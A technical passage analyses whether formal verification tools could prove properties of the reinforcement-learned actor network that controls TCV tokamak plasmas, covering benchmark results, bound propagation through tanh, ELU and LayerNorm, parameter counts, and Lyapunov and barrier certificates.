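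All the networks in the competition are small compared with those that tools can analyse in isolation. None has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The largest controller interface, in the airplane benchmark, has 12 inputs and 6 outputs, while the TCV actor takes 92 measurements and outputs 19 voltages.

Progress has been slow by this measure. The organisers reused the 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the returning tools proved, disproved and failed on essentially the same ones as before. The most notable change was that JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

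### The quadrotor: twelve dimensions, with effort

The quadrotor is a drone with four rotors. Its state has three coordinates each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. The equations of motion contain products, sines and cosines of these coordinates. The network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each with sigmoid activations (smooth S-shaped curves) and updates its command every 0.1 seconds. The specification requires the drone to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there, within a horizon of 5 seconds, or 50 control steps.

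Each position and velocity coordinate starts anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. The orientation and rotation rates start at exactly zero, so only six of the twelve state variables vary across the starting set.

CORA verified the property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds. It divided the three position coordinates into eight parts each and one velocity coordinate into two, which made 1,024 pieces, and analysed them in parallel. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting range was reduced from ±0.4 to ±0.004 in each of six dimensions, which left a trillionth of the original volume.

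Current tools can therefore verify a twelve-dimensional nonlinear plant, but only just, and depending on the tool, the proof takes half a minute or fails. The state of TCV's plant would have 100 dimensions, made up of 19 coil currents, the plasma current and 80 modes of vessel current. Halving the range of each dimension once would give about 10³⁰ pieces.

### Docking: four dimensions, still unsolved

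In the docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another in two dimensions. The state has two position and two velocity coordinates, and the equations of motion are linear. The controller was trained with reinforcement learning and has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, with tanh, another S-shaped curve, as the activation function. It has about 68,000 parameters, a quarter as many as the TCV actor, and issues one command per second for 40 seconds.

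The speed must never exceed 0.2 + 2nr metres per second, where r is the distance between the two craft in metres and n = 0.001027 is the orbital rate in radians per second. Each position coordinate starts between 70 and 106 metres, and each velocity coordinate starts between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second.

Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but no tool has proved it for the full range of starting velocities. CORA stopped without a verdict after 95 seconds because its reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach found a proof in about 7 seconds, but only for half the range.

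Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear specification, the only one of its kind in the competition. The numbers partly support this explanation. At the closest starting point, where r is 99 metres, the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest possible starting speed is 0.396. The safety margin is therefore less than 0.01 metres per second before the first command, so even a small over-approximation can touch the unsafe set. Halving the velocity range lowers the fastest starting speed to 0.198 and increases the margin to about 0.2.

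But CORA's set would explode whatever specification was being checked. Tools can propagate sets through linear equations with little error, so the growth probably comes from the error in bounding the network's output, which is fed back in at every step. This is worrying for TCV, where the network is larger and the plant is unstable.

A controller that divides the state space into cells and issues one fixed command in each cell has no activation functions to bound, so it can avoid that source of error. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) certified such a controller for a two-dimensional docking task. When verification failed, the method used the failed analysis to change the commands in particular cells until the proof succeeded. The TCV actor doesn't have this structure, so the method would not apply to it directly.

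### Continuous and discrete time

The ARCH-COMP results concern plants that move continuously. CLIPPER works in discrete time, so Akinwande and colleagues converted each plant with the Euler method, which replaces ẋ = f(x, u) with

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + δ·f(xₖ, uₖ),

where δ is the length of a step. They tested CLIPPER and five other tools on 12 instances from the 2025 benchmarks. CLIPPER solved 10, CORA 8, immrax 7, and CROWN-Reach and two older tools 4 each. But "solved" has two meanings here. Four of the specifications are false in discrete time, and for those a tool only had to compute the reachable sets. Of the eight true specifications, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. Neither they nor any other tool proved the quadrotor or docking properties.

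These results can't be combined directly with those from ARCH-COMP, because the Euler method can change whether a specification is true. One benchmark, TORA, is a cart on a spring that the controller has to bring into a target region within 5 seconds. All four competition tools verified its tanh controller in continuous time, but the same specification is false for the Euler version because the 0.5-second step is too coarse for an oscillating system. Without control, a frictionless cart on this spring would swing with constant amplitude. Each Euler step instead multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, so after ten steps it is about three times what it should be.

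A tool's success on one version of a system may not carry over to another either. CORA verified the quadrotor in continuous time in 33 seconds but reached no verdict on the Euler version. Akinwande and colleagues ran CORA as a competitor to their own tool, but they took its settings for each benchmark from CORA's competition scripts.

A discrete-time proof can be extended to continuous time by accounting for the error at each step and the motion between steps. Xie and Alanwar explain that the tool must bound the difference between the discrete map and the true motion at every step, add this bound to the reachable set, and enclose the motion between steps. For TCV, a theorem about FGE as a program would be a discrete-time result, because FGE advances in discrete time steps. A theorem about the physical equations that FGE approximates would need the extra bounds.

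A verification result can depend on how the tool models the controller's timing. immrax can't represent sample-and-hold, so it models the network as updating its command continuously. The single-pendulum controller violates its specification under this model, but the other three tools verified the same controller with sample-and-hold.

### What the benchmarks assume

Every ARCH-COMP plant is given as an explicit formula. Even the long equations for the double pendulum consist of sums, products, quotients, sines and cosines, and a tool can bound each operation and combine the results. FGE uses an iterative solver, so there is no comparable formula for a tool to break into such operations.

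In the standard set-up, the controller also reads the plant's state directly, or simple combinations of the state's coordinates. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* and also require ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The TCV actor does not read the state in either of these ways, so it does not fit the standard set-up.

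The competition benchmarks also contain very little uncertainty beyond the starting state. Only the unicycle, a simple model of a car, has a disturbance in its differential equations, and it is at most 0.0001 in size. None of the benchmarks models sensor noise, which a TCV specification has to include.

The fixed references make the TCV problem easier, and Nath and colleagues show how to use such knowledge. They wanted guarantees for motion planners with millions of parameters, but they consider closed-loop verification feasible only up to a few hundred neurons. They therefore fixed the planner's output in advance and verified only a small network, with at most 100 neurons, that keeps the vehicle close to the planned path. This worked for a quadcopter with a twelve-dimensional state. On TCV, however, the network that follows the references is the full actor, so fixing the references does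 not leave a smaller network to verify.

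## The actor network

The actor has no memory. At each control step it converts the measurements and references into a list of voltages, and the same inputs always give the same voltages. Tracey and colleagues point out that such a network can't accumulate an error over time, as the integral term of a PID controller does, which helps explain why some of the 2022 controllers settled at a small offset from their targets. The lack of memory makes verification easier, because a tool does not have to track hidden controller state alongside the plasma state.

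### The layers in order

Degrave and colleagues chose a network small enough to run within 50 microseconds on TCV's control computer. It works as follows:

1. A linear layer multiplies the inputs x by a matrix of weights and adds a constant (a bias) to each result. This gives 256 numbers, a = W₀x + b₀.
2. LayerNorm, short for layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the 256 numbers from each of them and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each result by a learned scale and adds a learned offset.
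3. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1.
4. Three more linear layers follow, each with 256 outputs. After each one, every number passes through an exponential linear unit (ELU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces a negative number x with eˣ − 1.
5. A final linear layer produces two numbers for each action: the mean and the spread of a Gaussian distribution.

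During training, the actor sampled each voltage from a Gaussian to explore alternative actions. This randomness has no use on the machine, so the team deployed only the means and removed the weights that computed the standard deviations. A verification tool would therefore analyse a deterministic function.

### Counting the parameters

Degrave and colleagues give a total of 266,280 parameters, but their description of the network omits the number of inputs, n. Calculating n from the total and the layer sizes gives 228.008, which can't be right because n must be a whole number. In this calculation, the first linear layer has 256n weights and 256 biases, LayerNorm has 512 parameters, and the three ELU layers have 3 × (256 × 256 + 256) = 197,376. The final layer has 38 outputs for 19 coils, which gives 38 × 257 = 9,766 parameters.

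With 20 actions instead of 19, the answer is exactly 226:

| Part of the actor | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First linear layer | 226 × 256 + 256 | 58,112 |
| LayerNorm | 2 × 256 | 512 |
| Three ELU layers | 3 × (256 × 256 + 256) | 197,376 |
| Final linear layer | 40 × 256 + 40 | 10,280 |
| Total | | 266,280 |

The conclusions of Felici's talk mention "20 actions", but an earlier slide lists 19 voltage commands. The 20 could be rounded, and it is unclear what a twentieth output would do.

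The evidence for the layer structure itself is stronger. For comparison, the team also trained three critics with the actor's feedforward structure, in widths of 256, 512 and 1,024 units, and reported 266,497, 926,209 and 3,425,281 parameters respectively. The same layer-by-layer sum, with a single output, gives exactly these totals if each critic has 266 inputs.

The input count is less certain. A total of 266,280 parameters also fits 246 inputs if the 20 spreads were separate parameters instead of outputs of the last layer. That contradicts the published description, but it would explain the critics' size, since a critic needs the action as well as the actor's inputs, and 246 + 20 = 266. The team's published code for computing the control targets should settle the number.

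According to Tracey and colleagues, the actor's inputs are 92 measurements plus the references, so if there are 226 inputs, 134 would be references. The coordinates of the 32 outline points account for 64 of these. The limit point, where the plasma touches the wall or has its active X-point, takes two more, and the plasma current takes one. The remaining 67 would have to be X-point positions and optional targets such as elongation, which seems like a lot. Still, most of the actor's inputs are probably references.

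### References as a known offset

This is good news for verification, because the references are a fixed table inside the deployed program. Split the inputs into measurements m and references r(t), and the first layer becomes

a = W_m·m + W_r·r(t) + b₀ = W_m·m + b(t).

At each step, b(t) is a list of 256 known numbers, so a tool can compute it in advance and treat the actor as a network with 92 inputs and a first-layer bias that changes slightly from step to step.

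A one-second discharge has 10,000 steps and so 10,000 versions of this network, but a tool need not check them one by one. The team specified the targets at a series of times and interpolated linearly between them. If the interpolation applies to the values that the actor receives, b(t) moves along a straight line between two such times:

b(s) = (1 − s)·b_start + s·b_end, with s between 0 and 1.

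A single check with 93 variables, the measurements and s, would then cover the whole stretch.

Later actors are less convenient to verify. To reduce the steady error in plasma current, Tracey and colleagues gave the network an extra input, the average plasma-current error since the start of control. This average depends on the plasma's past behavior, so it can't be tabulated in advance and would be another state variable in a closed-loop proof.

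### Bounding the output

Suppose each measurement lies in a known interval. Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on the voltages without trying individual inputs. Its simplest version, interval bound propagation, pushes the intervals forward through the network one layer at a time, as *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes. For a linear layer y = Wx + b with each x between l and u, the limits are

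y_min = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and y_max = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. An ELU or tanh never decreases, so its limits are just its values at the two ends of the interval.

Intervals widen quickly in a layer with 256 inputs. Suppose every weight is 1/16 or −1/16, roughly the size of this network's weights at the start of training. If each input is uncertain by ±r, the output can be off by as much as 256 × r/16 = 16r. Three such layers multiply the uncertainty by up to 4,096. Independent random errors would mostly cancel, and the typical output error would stay near r, but interval arithmetic must cover the case where all 256 errors add in the same direction.

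Linear bound propagation keeps track of where the uncertainty came from. It encloses each nonlinear unit between two straight lines. Take an ELU whose input x lies between −1 and 1. The output runs from e⁻¹ − 1 ≈ −0.632 to 1. Because the ELU curves upwards, the chord between its end points lies above it, and any tangent lies below it. The chord has slope 1.632/2 = 0.816, and the tangent with the same slope touches the curve at x = ln 0.816 ≈ −0.203. This gives

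0.816x − 0.018 ≤ ELU(x) ≤ 0.816x + 0.184.

For a given x, the output is now uncertain by only 0.20, compared with 1.63 for the interval.

The benefit appears when a later layer combines units that share an input. If the next layer computes ELU(x) − x, for example, the true range is 0 to 0.37. Interval arithmetic gives −1.63 to 2 because it lets the two terms vary separately. With the straight lines, most of x cancels, and the result is −0.20 to 0.37.

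A tool applies this idea backwards, from a voltage to the measurements. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) sets out the recursion. To bound a voltage from below, the tool writes it as a weighted sum of the last layer's units. It replaces each unit with its lower line where the weight is positive and its upper line where the weight is negative, then substitutes the linear layer before that, and repeats. The result is a single inequality,

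voltage ≥ A·m + c,

and its lowest value over the box of measurements is A⁺l + A⁻u + c. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives this last step in the same form.

The lines for a unit depend on the interval its input can occupy, so the tool must first bound that input, usually by running the same backward calculation from that unit. The actor has 1,024 units (256 tanh and 768 ELU), slightly more than any network in ARCH-COMP. Each unit's input needs an upper and a lower bound, which takes about 2,000 backward calculations in total, and a GPU can do many of them at once.

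If the final bound is too loose, the tool can split the ranges of a few of the 92 measurements or the input ranges of individual units. For the ELU discussed above, splitting the input range at zero makes the function exactly linear on the positive side and reduces the gap on the negative side from 0.20 to 0.08. A ReLU has a wider gap of 0.5 on the original interval, but one split at zero removes the gap on both sides. Methods that find exact answers by enumerating linear pieces therefore work for ReLU networks but not for this actor, because its units are curved and need ever smaller pieces.

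### Why LayerNorm is harder

An ELU is a curve with one input, whereas each output of LayerNorm depends on all 256 numbers:

zᵢ = (aᵢ − μ)/√(v + ε).

Here μ is the mean of the 256 numbers, v is their variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To bound zᵢ from above, a tool needs a lower bound on √(v + ε). If that lower bound is close to zero, the upper bound on zᵢ can be very large.

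In a simple case, half of the numbers are 1 and half are −1, so the mean is 0 and the spread is 1. If each number is uncertain by ±0.1, interval arithmetic puts the mean between −0.1 and 0.1 and the spread between 0.8 and 1.2. For a positive number, aᵢ − μ also lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The calculated range for zᵢ is therefore 0.8/1.2 ≈ 0.67 to 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, while the true range is about 0.80 to 1.22. With an uncertainty of ±0.3, the calculated range widens to 0.25 to 4. At ±0.5, the lower bound on the spread reaches zero and only ε keeps the upper bound on zᵢ finite, although the true value never exceeds 3.

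*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) traces the same problem in language models to the squares (aᵢ − μ)² in the variance. When the range of aᵢ − μ includes zero, the linear lower bound on its square is zero, so that unit contributes nothing to the lower bound on the variance. Removing the division from LayerNorm and retraining made the certified bounds much tighter, while accuracy fell slightly on one text-classification dataset and rose slightly on another. A TCV actor could be retrained in the same way, but text-classification results are weak evidence about how well it would then control a plasma.

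*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that, however small the spread, no zᵢ in LayerNorm's output can exceed √(d − 1) in size, where d is the number of units. This holds with or without ε. For the actor, the limit is √255 ≈ 16, which is almost no help because the next operation is tanh, and tanh is practically 1 at 16. When a tool has no useful bound on the spread, the tanh keeps the output bounds from growing large, but they are little tighter than −1 and 1.

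The actor's design offers a better way out. In a language model, LayerNorm comes after many nonlinear layers, but in the actor only one linear layer comes before it. The variance is therefore

v(m) = ‖P(W_m·m + b(t))‖²/256,

where P subtracts the mean from a list of numbers. This is a convex quadratic function of 92 variables, and standard optimisation software can find its minimum over a box of measurements to any desired accuracy. A tool could calculate that minimum first and use it as the lower bound on the spread, with no need to combine 256 separate intervals.

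The minimum is also unlikely to be zero. The spread is zero only if all 256 numbers are equal, which imposes 255 equations on 92 unknown measurements. No set of measurements satisfies them all, barring a coincidence in the weights. The minimum could still be small enough to cause trouble, and only a calculation with the real weights would show whether it is.

### Which tools could read this network

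The open-loop competition VNN-COMP is the best guide to what tools can handle when there is no plant. It had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

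The competition report includes each team's description of its own tool, and none of these mentions ELU or LayerNorm. The description of the winner, α,β-CROWN, lists support for ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and trigonometric functions, as well as transformers and general computation graphs. The description of PyRAT, which came third, lists ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and transformers. nnenum and Bright handle ReLU networks, so the actor's tanh layer would already rule them out. α,β-CROWN or PyRAT may well support both ELU and LayerNorm, since the descriptions are short and their lists are only examples.

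Even a tool without them might accept a rewritten actor. LayerNorm consists of averages, squares, a square root and a division. An ELU can be written as

ELU(x) = ReLU(x) + e^(min(x, 0)) − 1.

The tool encloses each operation separately, which gives looser bounds than enclosing the whole ELU at once. For x between −1 and 1, the lines bounding the ReLU term alone are 0.5 apart at x = 0, whereas the lines bounding the whole ELU are 0.2 apart.

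Adding a missing operation would probably take little work. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the tool Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 competition.

One competition benchmark suggests that LayerNorm is hard to verify, not just missing from the lists. For this benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team proposed small vision transformers and replaced their layer normalisation with batch normalisation because transformers are hard to verify. After training, batch normalisation divides by a fixed number instead of a standard deviation computed from the current input, so a tool can treat it as a linear layer.

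### The actor's size beside the benchmarks

By parameter count, the actor would be an average entry. The figures for the benchmarks come from Ladner and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Nonlinear operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone controller) | 275 | 6 | ReLU |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | ReLU |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Includes softmax |
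| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | 4 | Includes ReLU |
| **TCV actor** | **266,280** | **92** | **tanh, ELU, LayerNorm** |
| Distribution-shift detector | 342,000–855,000 | 792 | ReLU, sigmoid |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 and 3,072 | ReLU |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | ReLU, max pooling |

The distribution-shift detector is the closest match to the actor. It is also fully connected, its sigmoid units are curved like tanh, and it has more parameters and inputs than the actor. Size alone should therefore not prevent open-loop tools from verifying the actor.

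The width of the input set matters at least as much as the parameter count. In the vision-transformer benchmark, each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. A check that covers sensor noise around one set of TCV measurements would be similar, since each measurement would vary only a little. Covering every plasma from handover to shutdown would be far more demanding, and we can't infer from success on image benchmarks whether a tool could manage it.

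The network that a verification tool analyses also differs slightly from the program that runs. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real arithmetic, while real networks run with rounding errors that depend on the software and hardware. The TCV actor runs on a different type of processor from the one used in training. These differences would not invalidate a proof with a reasonable margin, but they might invalidate a voltage bound that holds only narrowly.

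### What could be proved about the actor alone

Formally verifying an actor requires its trained weights, which Degrave and colleagues do not list among their published materials. Each experiment had its own actor, so each would need a separate proof.

The simplest claim to verify is that, for all measurements in a given box, the actor outputs voltages within each coil's limits. With an upper and a lower limit for each of the 19 coils, this gives 38 inequalities per step. Training included a penalty for exceeding these limits, according to Felici's list of reward components.

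A cruder version holds for all measurements. The tanh layer always outputs 256 numbers between −1 and 1, so the remaining layers can produce only a finite range of voltages. A tool could compute this range once, for all times and references, without analysing LayerNorm. The range would probably be much wider than the power supplies allow, because the calculation has to include combinations of the 256 numbers that no measurements produce.

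**Sensitivity to sensor error.** The second kind of claim is that if each measurement j is wrong by at most εⱼ, the voltage of coil k changes by at most δₖ. For small errors, the largest change is about Σⱼ |Jₖⱼ|εⱼ, where Jₖⱼ is the slope of voltage k with respect to measurement j. If all 92 measurements contribute equally to this sum, it is √92 ≈ 9.6 times the typical effect of independent errors of that size. A proved bound could therefore be large even for an actor that copes well with ordinary noise.

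A check around one recorded set of measurements has the same form as the image benchmarks, but checking a claim about every pair of nearby measurements requires comparing two copies of the network. The competition's older specification language could not express this comparison, but VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows one property to apply the same network several times.

**Closeness to a linear controller.** The LinearizeNN benchmark suggests a more useful claim. A tool there has to prove that a neural controller's output stays within a fixed margin of a linear formula throughout a region. For the TCV actor, the claim would be

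|u(m) − (K·m + k₀)| ≤ e

for all measurements m near an operating point. The actor would then be equivalent to a classical linear controller K with a bounded error e, which an engineer could study with ordinary control theory. The benchmark network is nearly as large as the actor but has only 4 inputs that vary, so it is not clear that the method would give a usefully small e with 92.

### Why none of this makes the plasma stable

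An actor that always requests zero volts would pass the first two tests but lose any vertically unstable plasma. It passes because it never exceeds a voltage limit and sensor errors have no effect on it.

In fact, a low sensitivity can be the opposite of what stability requires. In a much simplified model, feedback adds a term −kz to the natural growth γz of a vertical displacement z, so that

ż = (γ − k)z.

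The displacement shrinks only if k is greater than γ. For the TCV plasma with a growth rate of 1.4 kHz, k would have to exceed 1,400 per second. A sensitivity bound gives an upper limit on the actor's contribution to k, but proving stability requires a lower limit. Also, k is the product of three factors: how much a displacement changes the measurements, how much the measurements change the voltages, and how much the voltages move the plasma. An open-loop tool can bound only the second factor.

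A broken sensor could make the controller ineffective without violating either guarantee. Suppose one magnetic probe fails and reports an enormous value that nothing upstream clips. That value dominates all 256 outputs of the first layer, and LayerNorm then divides by their large spread, which shrinks the contribution of the other 91 measurements almost to nothing. The voltages would stay within their proved range and hardly respond to further sensor errors, but they would also hardly respond to changes in the plasma.

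VNN-COMP includes a few stability benchmarks. In one of them, LSNC-ReLU, the network contains a controller, a Lyapunov function (an energy-like quantity that should fall along every trajectory) and a second small network trained to imitate a drone's motion. A verification tool can prove stability properties because the network includes this model of the plant. The whole benchmark has 275 parameters and 6 inputs. The TCV actor alone is almost a thousand times larger, and proving stability would also require a network to model the plasma.

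## The critic network used only in training

The critic scored the actor's voltage commands during training and never runs on TCV. It has 718,337 parameters, about 2.7 times as many as the actor.

### What the critic computes

At each control step, the critic receives the measurements, the references and the latest voltage command, which first passes through tanh. These go into a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer with 256 units. Unlike the actor's layers, an LSTM carries information from one step to the next. Each unit updates a stored number c by the rule

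cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ,

where gₜ is a new value computed from the inputs. The "gates" fₜ and iₜ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old number stays and how much of the new value enters. The critic joins the LSTM's outputs to the original inputs and passes everything through two layers of 256 ELU units. A final linear layer then produces a single number, the Q-value.

Roughly three quarters of the parameters are in the LSTM. The exact split is uncertain because the published layer sizes don't quite reproduce the total. They give 1,280n + 395,009 parameters for n inputs, which would match the total only if n were 252.6.

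The Q-value estimates the discounted sum of future rewards:

Q(history, uₜ) = E[rₜ + λrₜ₊₁ + λ²rₜ₊₂ + …], with λ = 0.99.

Here uₜ is the voltage command, r is the reward at each step, and E is the average over noise and the actor's exploratory randomness. The reward for a perfect plasma is 0.01 per step, so without penalties Q lies between 0 and 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. Rewards from the next 10 milliseconds make up 63% of that maximum.

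### Why memory helps

Much of the plasma's state is hidden, so one set of measurements does not determine the rewards that will follow. Delays add to the problem. Suppose two simulated plasmas give identical readings, but in one of them the coils received a strong command a few steps ago that has not yet affected the sensors. A critic without memory must give the same new command the same score in both cases, whereas a recurrent critic can use its memory of earlier steps to score them differently. The team trained on sequences of 64 steps, or 6.4 milliseconds.

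Degrave and colleagues measured the benefit of the recurrent critic by replacing it with feedforward critics and keeping the actor's design unchanged. A feedforward critic of almost exactly the actor's size produced a notably worse actor. The actor was still worse when the critic's layers were widened to 512 or 1,024 units, even though the largest version has nearly five times as many parameters as the recurrent critic. The recurrent critic's advantage therefore came mainly from its memory rather than its size. None of the feedforward critics received several past measurements at once, so the comparison doesn't show that the memory has to be an LSTM.

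### What the critic's absence means for a proof

A closed-loop theorem would concern only the deployed actor, its references and the plant model, so the critic's size and memory would not make the proof harder. A successful proof would not depend on the accuracy of the critic's estimates either. A poor critic may produce a poor actor, but a sound tool would then fail to verify that actor.

This advantage would disappear if the actor had a memory too. Degrave and colleagues suggest that a recurrent actor could in future remove the small constant offsets from the targets, but warn that it might adapt too closely to the simulator. An LSTM with 256 units passes 512 numbers from each step to the next (256 stored values and 256 outputs). A verification tool would have to track all of them as well as the plant's 100 or so dimensions.

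### Certificate functions

Reachability analysis would have to follow the plasma for 10,000 control steps, and its error would accumulate. A *certificate function* avoids this by assigning a number to each state. If that number changes in the required way over a single step from every state in a region, the property holds for the whole trajectory. The critic looks like a candidate because it already estimates expected future reward as a single number.

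Let g(x) be the state one control step after x, with the actor in charge. A *Lyapunov function* V proves stability around an equilibrium x* if

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region;
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in the region, for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

V then shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step, and the state converges to x*. The trajectory must also stay in the region, usually a set of the form {V(x) < ρ}. In continuous time, the second condition becomes ∇V(x)·ẋ ≤ −κV(x). For the simplified vertical motion ż = (γ − k)z, the function V = z² changes at the rate −2(k − γ)V, so it is a Lyapunov function when the feedback k exceeds the growth rate γ.

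A *barrier function* h proves safety without requiring convergence. It must satisfy

- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe x;
- h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) whenever h(x) ≥ 0, for some fixed α between 0 and 1.

If h starts at or above zero, it may fall but never below zero, so the state stays safe. This suits limits on coil current or vertical position, while a Lyapunov function is closer to what tracking requires.

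Noise weakens the Lyapunov condition but need not destroy it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* sets out a version in which disturbances can add up to ν to V at each step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν.

If ν is at most κρ, a state with V ≤ ρ stays within that limit, because (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. On TCV, ν would have to cover sensor noise and power-supply offsets.

### Certificates trained together with controllers

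Most recent work trains the controller and its Lyapunov function together. An optimiser searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions, and training continues on those counterexamples. A verifier then checks the trained controller and function together over the whole region.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, made the final check easier. The tool α,β-CROWN searches boxes, but the region {V(x) < ρ} generally isn't a box. Earlier methods therefore required V to decrease throughout a surrounding box, including parts from which the system may never recover. For each state in the box, Yang and colleagues require only that either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V decreases and the next state is still in the box. With this condition, they verified a controller for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a system for which they could always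 find violations of the older condition.

They also verified a quadrotor that senses its surroundings only through six lidar rays, which is closer to TCV's situation. A second network estimates the hidden state, and the Lyapunov function depends on both the true state and the estimation error, which together have eight dimensions. The TCV actor has no separate state estimator, so it has no explicit estimation error to include in a Lyapunov function.

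In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) worked in continuous time, where the verification tool must also bound the gradient of V and its product with the dynamics. They verified two-dimensional systems in about four seconds each, but a four-dimensional cart-pole (a cart balancing a pole) took 21 hours. In six dimensions, they proved only that trajectories starting in one set can't leave it.

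A third study in the table, *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025), also examined controllers that had already been trained.

| Work | System | Dimensions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, state visible | 6 | Proof in 1.1 hours |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8, including estimation error | Proof in 8.9 hours |
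| Li, Zhong and colleagues | Cart-pole | 4 | Proof in 21 hours |
| Li, Zhong and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Proof for one set only, in 58 hours |
| Li, Zhong and colleagues | Full quadrotor | 12 | Over a million sampled trajectories converged; no proof |
| Long and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, trained with its certificate | 6 | Proof |
| Long and colleagues | Pendulum and cart-pole, controllers already trained | 2 and 4 | Condition held at every sampled state; no proof |

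Every proof in the table is for a controller that the researchers trained together with its certificate. The 2022 actor is already trained, so it is closer to the last row.

### Certificates from value functions

A value function gives the expected future reward from a state, and reinforcement learning often produces one as a by-product. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) proved that it can serve as a barrier function if the reward is designed for safety. The system earns a reward of 1 per step while it is safe, and the run ends at the first violation. With a discount factor λ of 0.99, a state from which some controller can stay safe forever has an optimal value of 1/(1 − λ) = 100. A state that must fail within H steps has a value of at most (1 − λᴴ)/(1 − λ). Subtracting a threshold between these two values from the optimal value function gives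 a barrier function.

A learned value function also works if its error is below λᴴ/(2(1 − λ)) everywhere. For H = 10, this allows an error of 45 points out of 100. If a doomed plasma could last 50 milliseconds, or 500 control steps, the limit would be 0.33 points. The theorem establishes only that a safe action exists, but a proof about TCV must show that the actor takes it.

Training can produce a good controller without producing a good certificate. In one of Tan and colleagues' cart-pole experiments, the trained networks earned the full 500 points in every run, but the barrier conditions held at only about 75% of sampled states.

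Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, used a function Q(x, u) of state and action, which is closer to what the TCV critic computes. In their convention, low values are safe. Whenever Q(x, u) ≤ 0, they require that x is safe and that some next action keeps Q at or below zero. A Q-function trained with discounting does not automatically meet these conditions, so they retrained theirs on counterexamples before verifying it. With an ordinary fully connected network, they obtained no verified safe set on any of four tasks. A network that multiplies a state term by an action term succeeded on all four, but it had only 2,560 parameters and the tasks had three to six inputs.

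### Could the TCV critic serve as a certificate?

The critic takes a history and an action as input, whereas a certificate takes a state. Substituting the actor's own command removes the action, but the history is harder to remove, and a certificate built directly on the critic would bring the LSTM's 512 numbers back into the proof. The LSTM's gates also multiply uncertain quantities, and verification tools bound these products loosely. For example, when a gate between 0 and 1 multiplies a new value between −1 and 1, the standard linear bounds at the midpoint of both ranges are −0.5 and 0.5, although the true product there is 0.

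Training a new function as the certificate, using the simulator's full state, would be better. A certificate never runs on the machine, so it can use currents that no sensor measures. Degrave and colleagues suggest giving a future critic this kind of extra information for a different purpose, which is to expand the set of control targets without needing more real-time estimates. That critic would be a more natural starting point for a certificate than the existing one. The certificate would also have to depend on the references, because the target equilibrium moves during a discharge.

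Discounting is a separate obstacle. Let ℓ(x) be the shortfall from a perfect reward at one step, and J(x) the discounted sum of present and future shortfalls. Leaving noise aside, J(x) = ℓ(x) + λJ(g(x)), so

J(g(x)) − J(x) = [(1 − λ)J(x) − ℓ(x)]/λ.

J therefore decreases only if the present shortfall exceeds (1 − λ)J(x), which is a weighted average of present and future shortfalls. Suppose the plasma's outline is 3 millimetres off target, drifts to 8 millimetres off, and then returns. The default shape score is perfect for errors up to 5 millimetres, so if the other goals are met, the shortfall ℓ is zero at first and J rises by about 1% per step. This rise violates the Lyapunov condition, even though the loop may be stable.

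Long and colleagues address this by adding a learned correction to the value function. They also allow V to increase temporarily, provided that a weighted average of V over the next M steps is below its present value. Their example is the system xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ, whose optimal controller is stable for any discount factor above 1/3. A standard one-step certificate proves stability only above 0.81, and averaging over two steps lowers that bound to 0.62. For TCV, each extra step would add another copy of the actor and the plasma model to the calculation.

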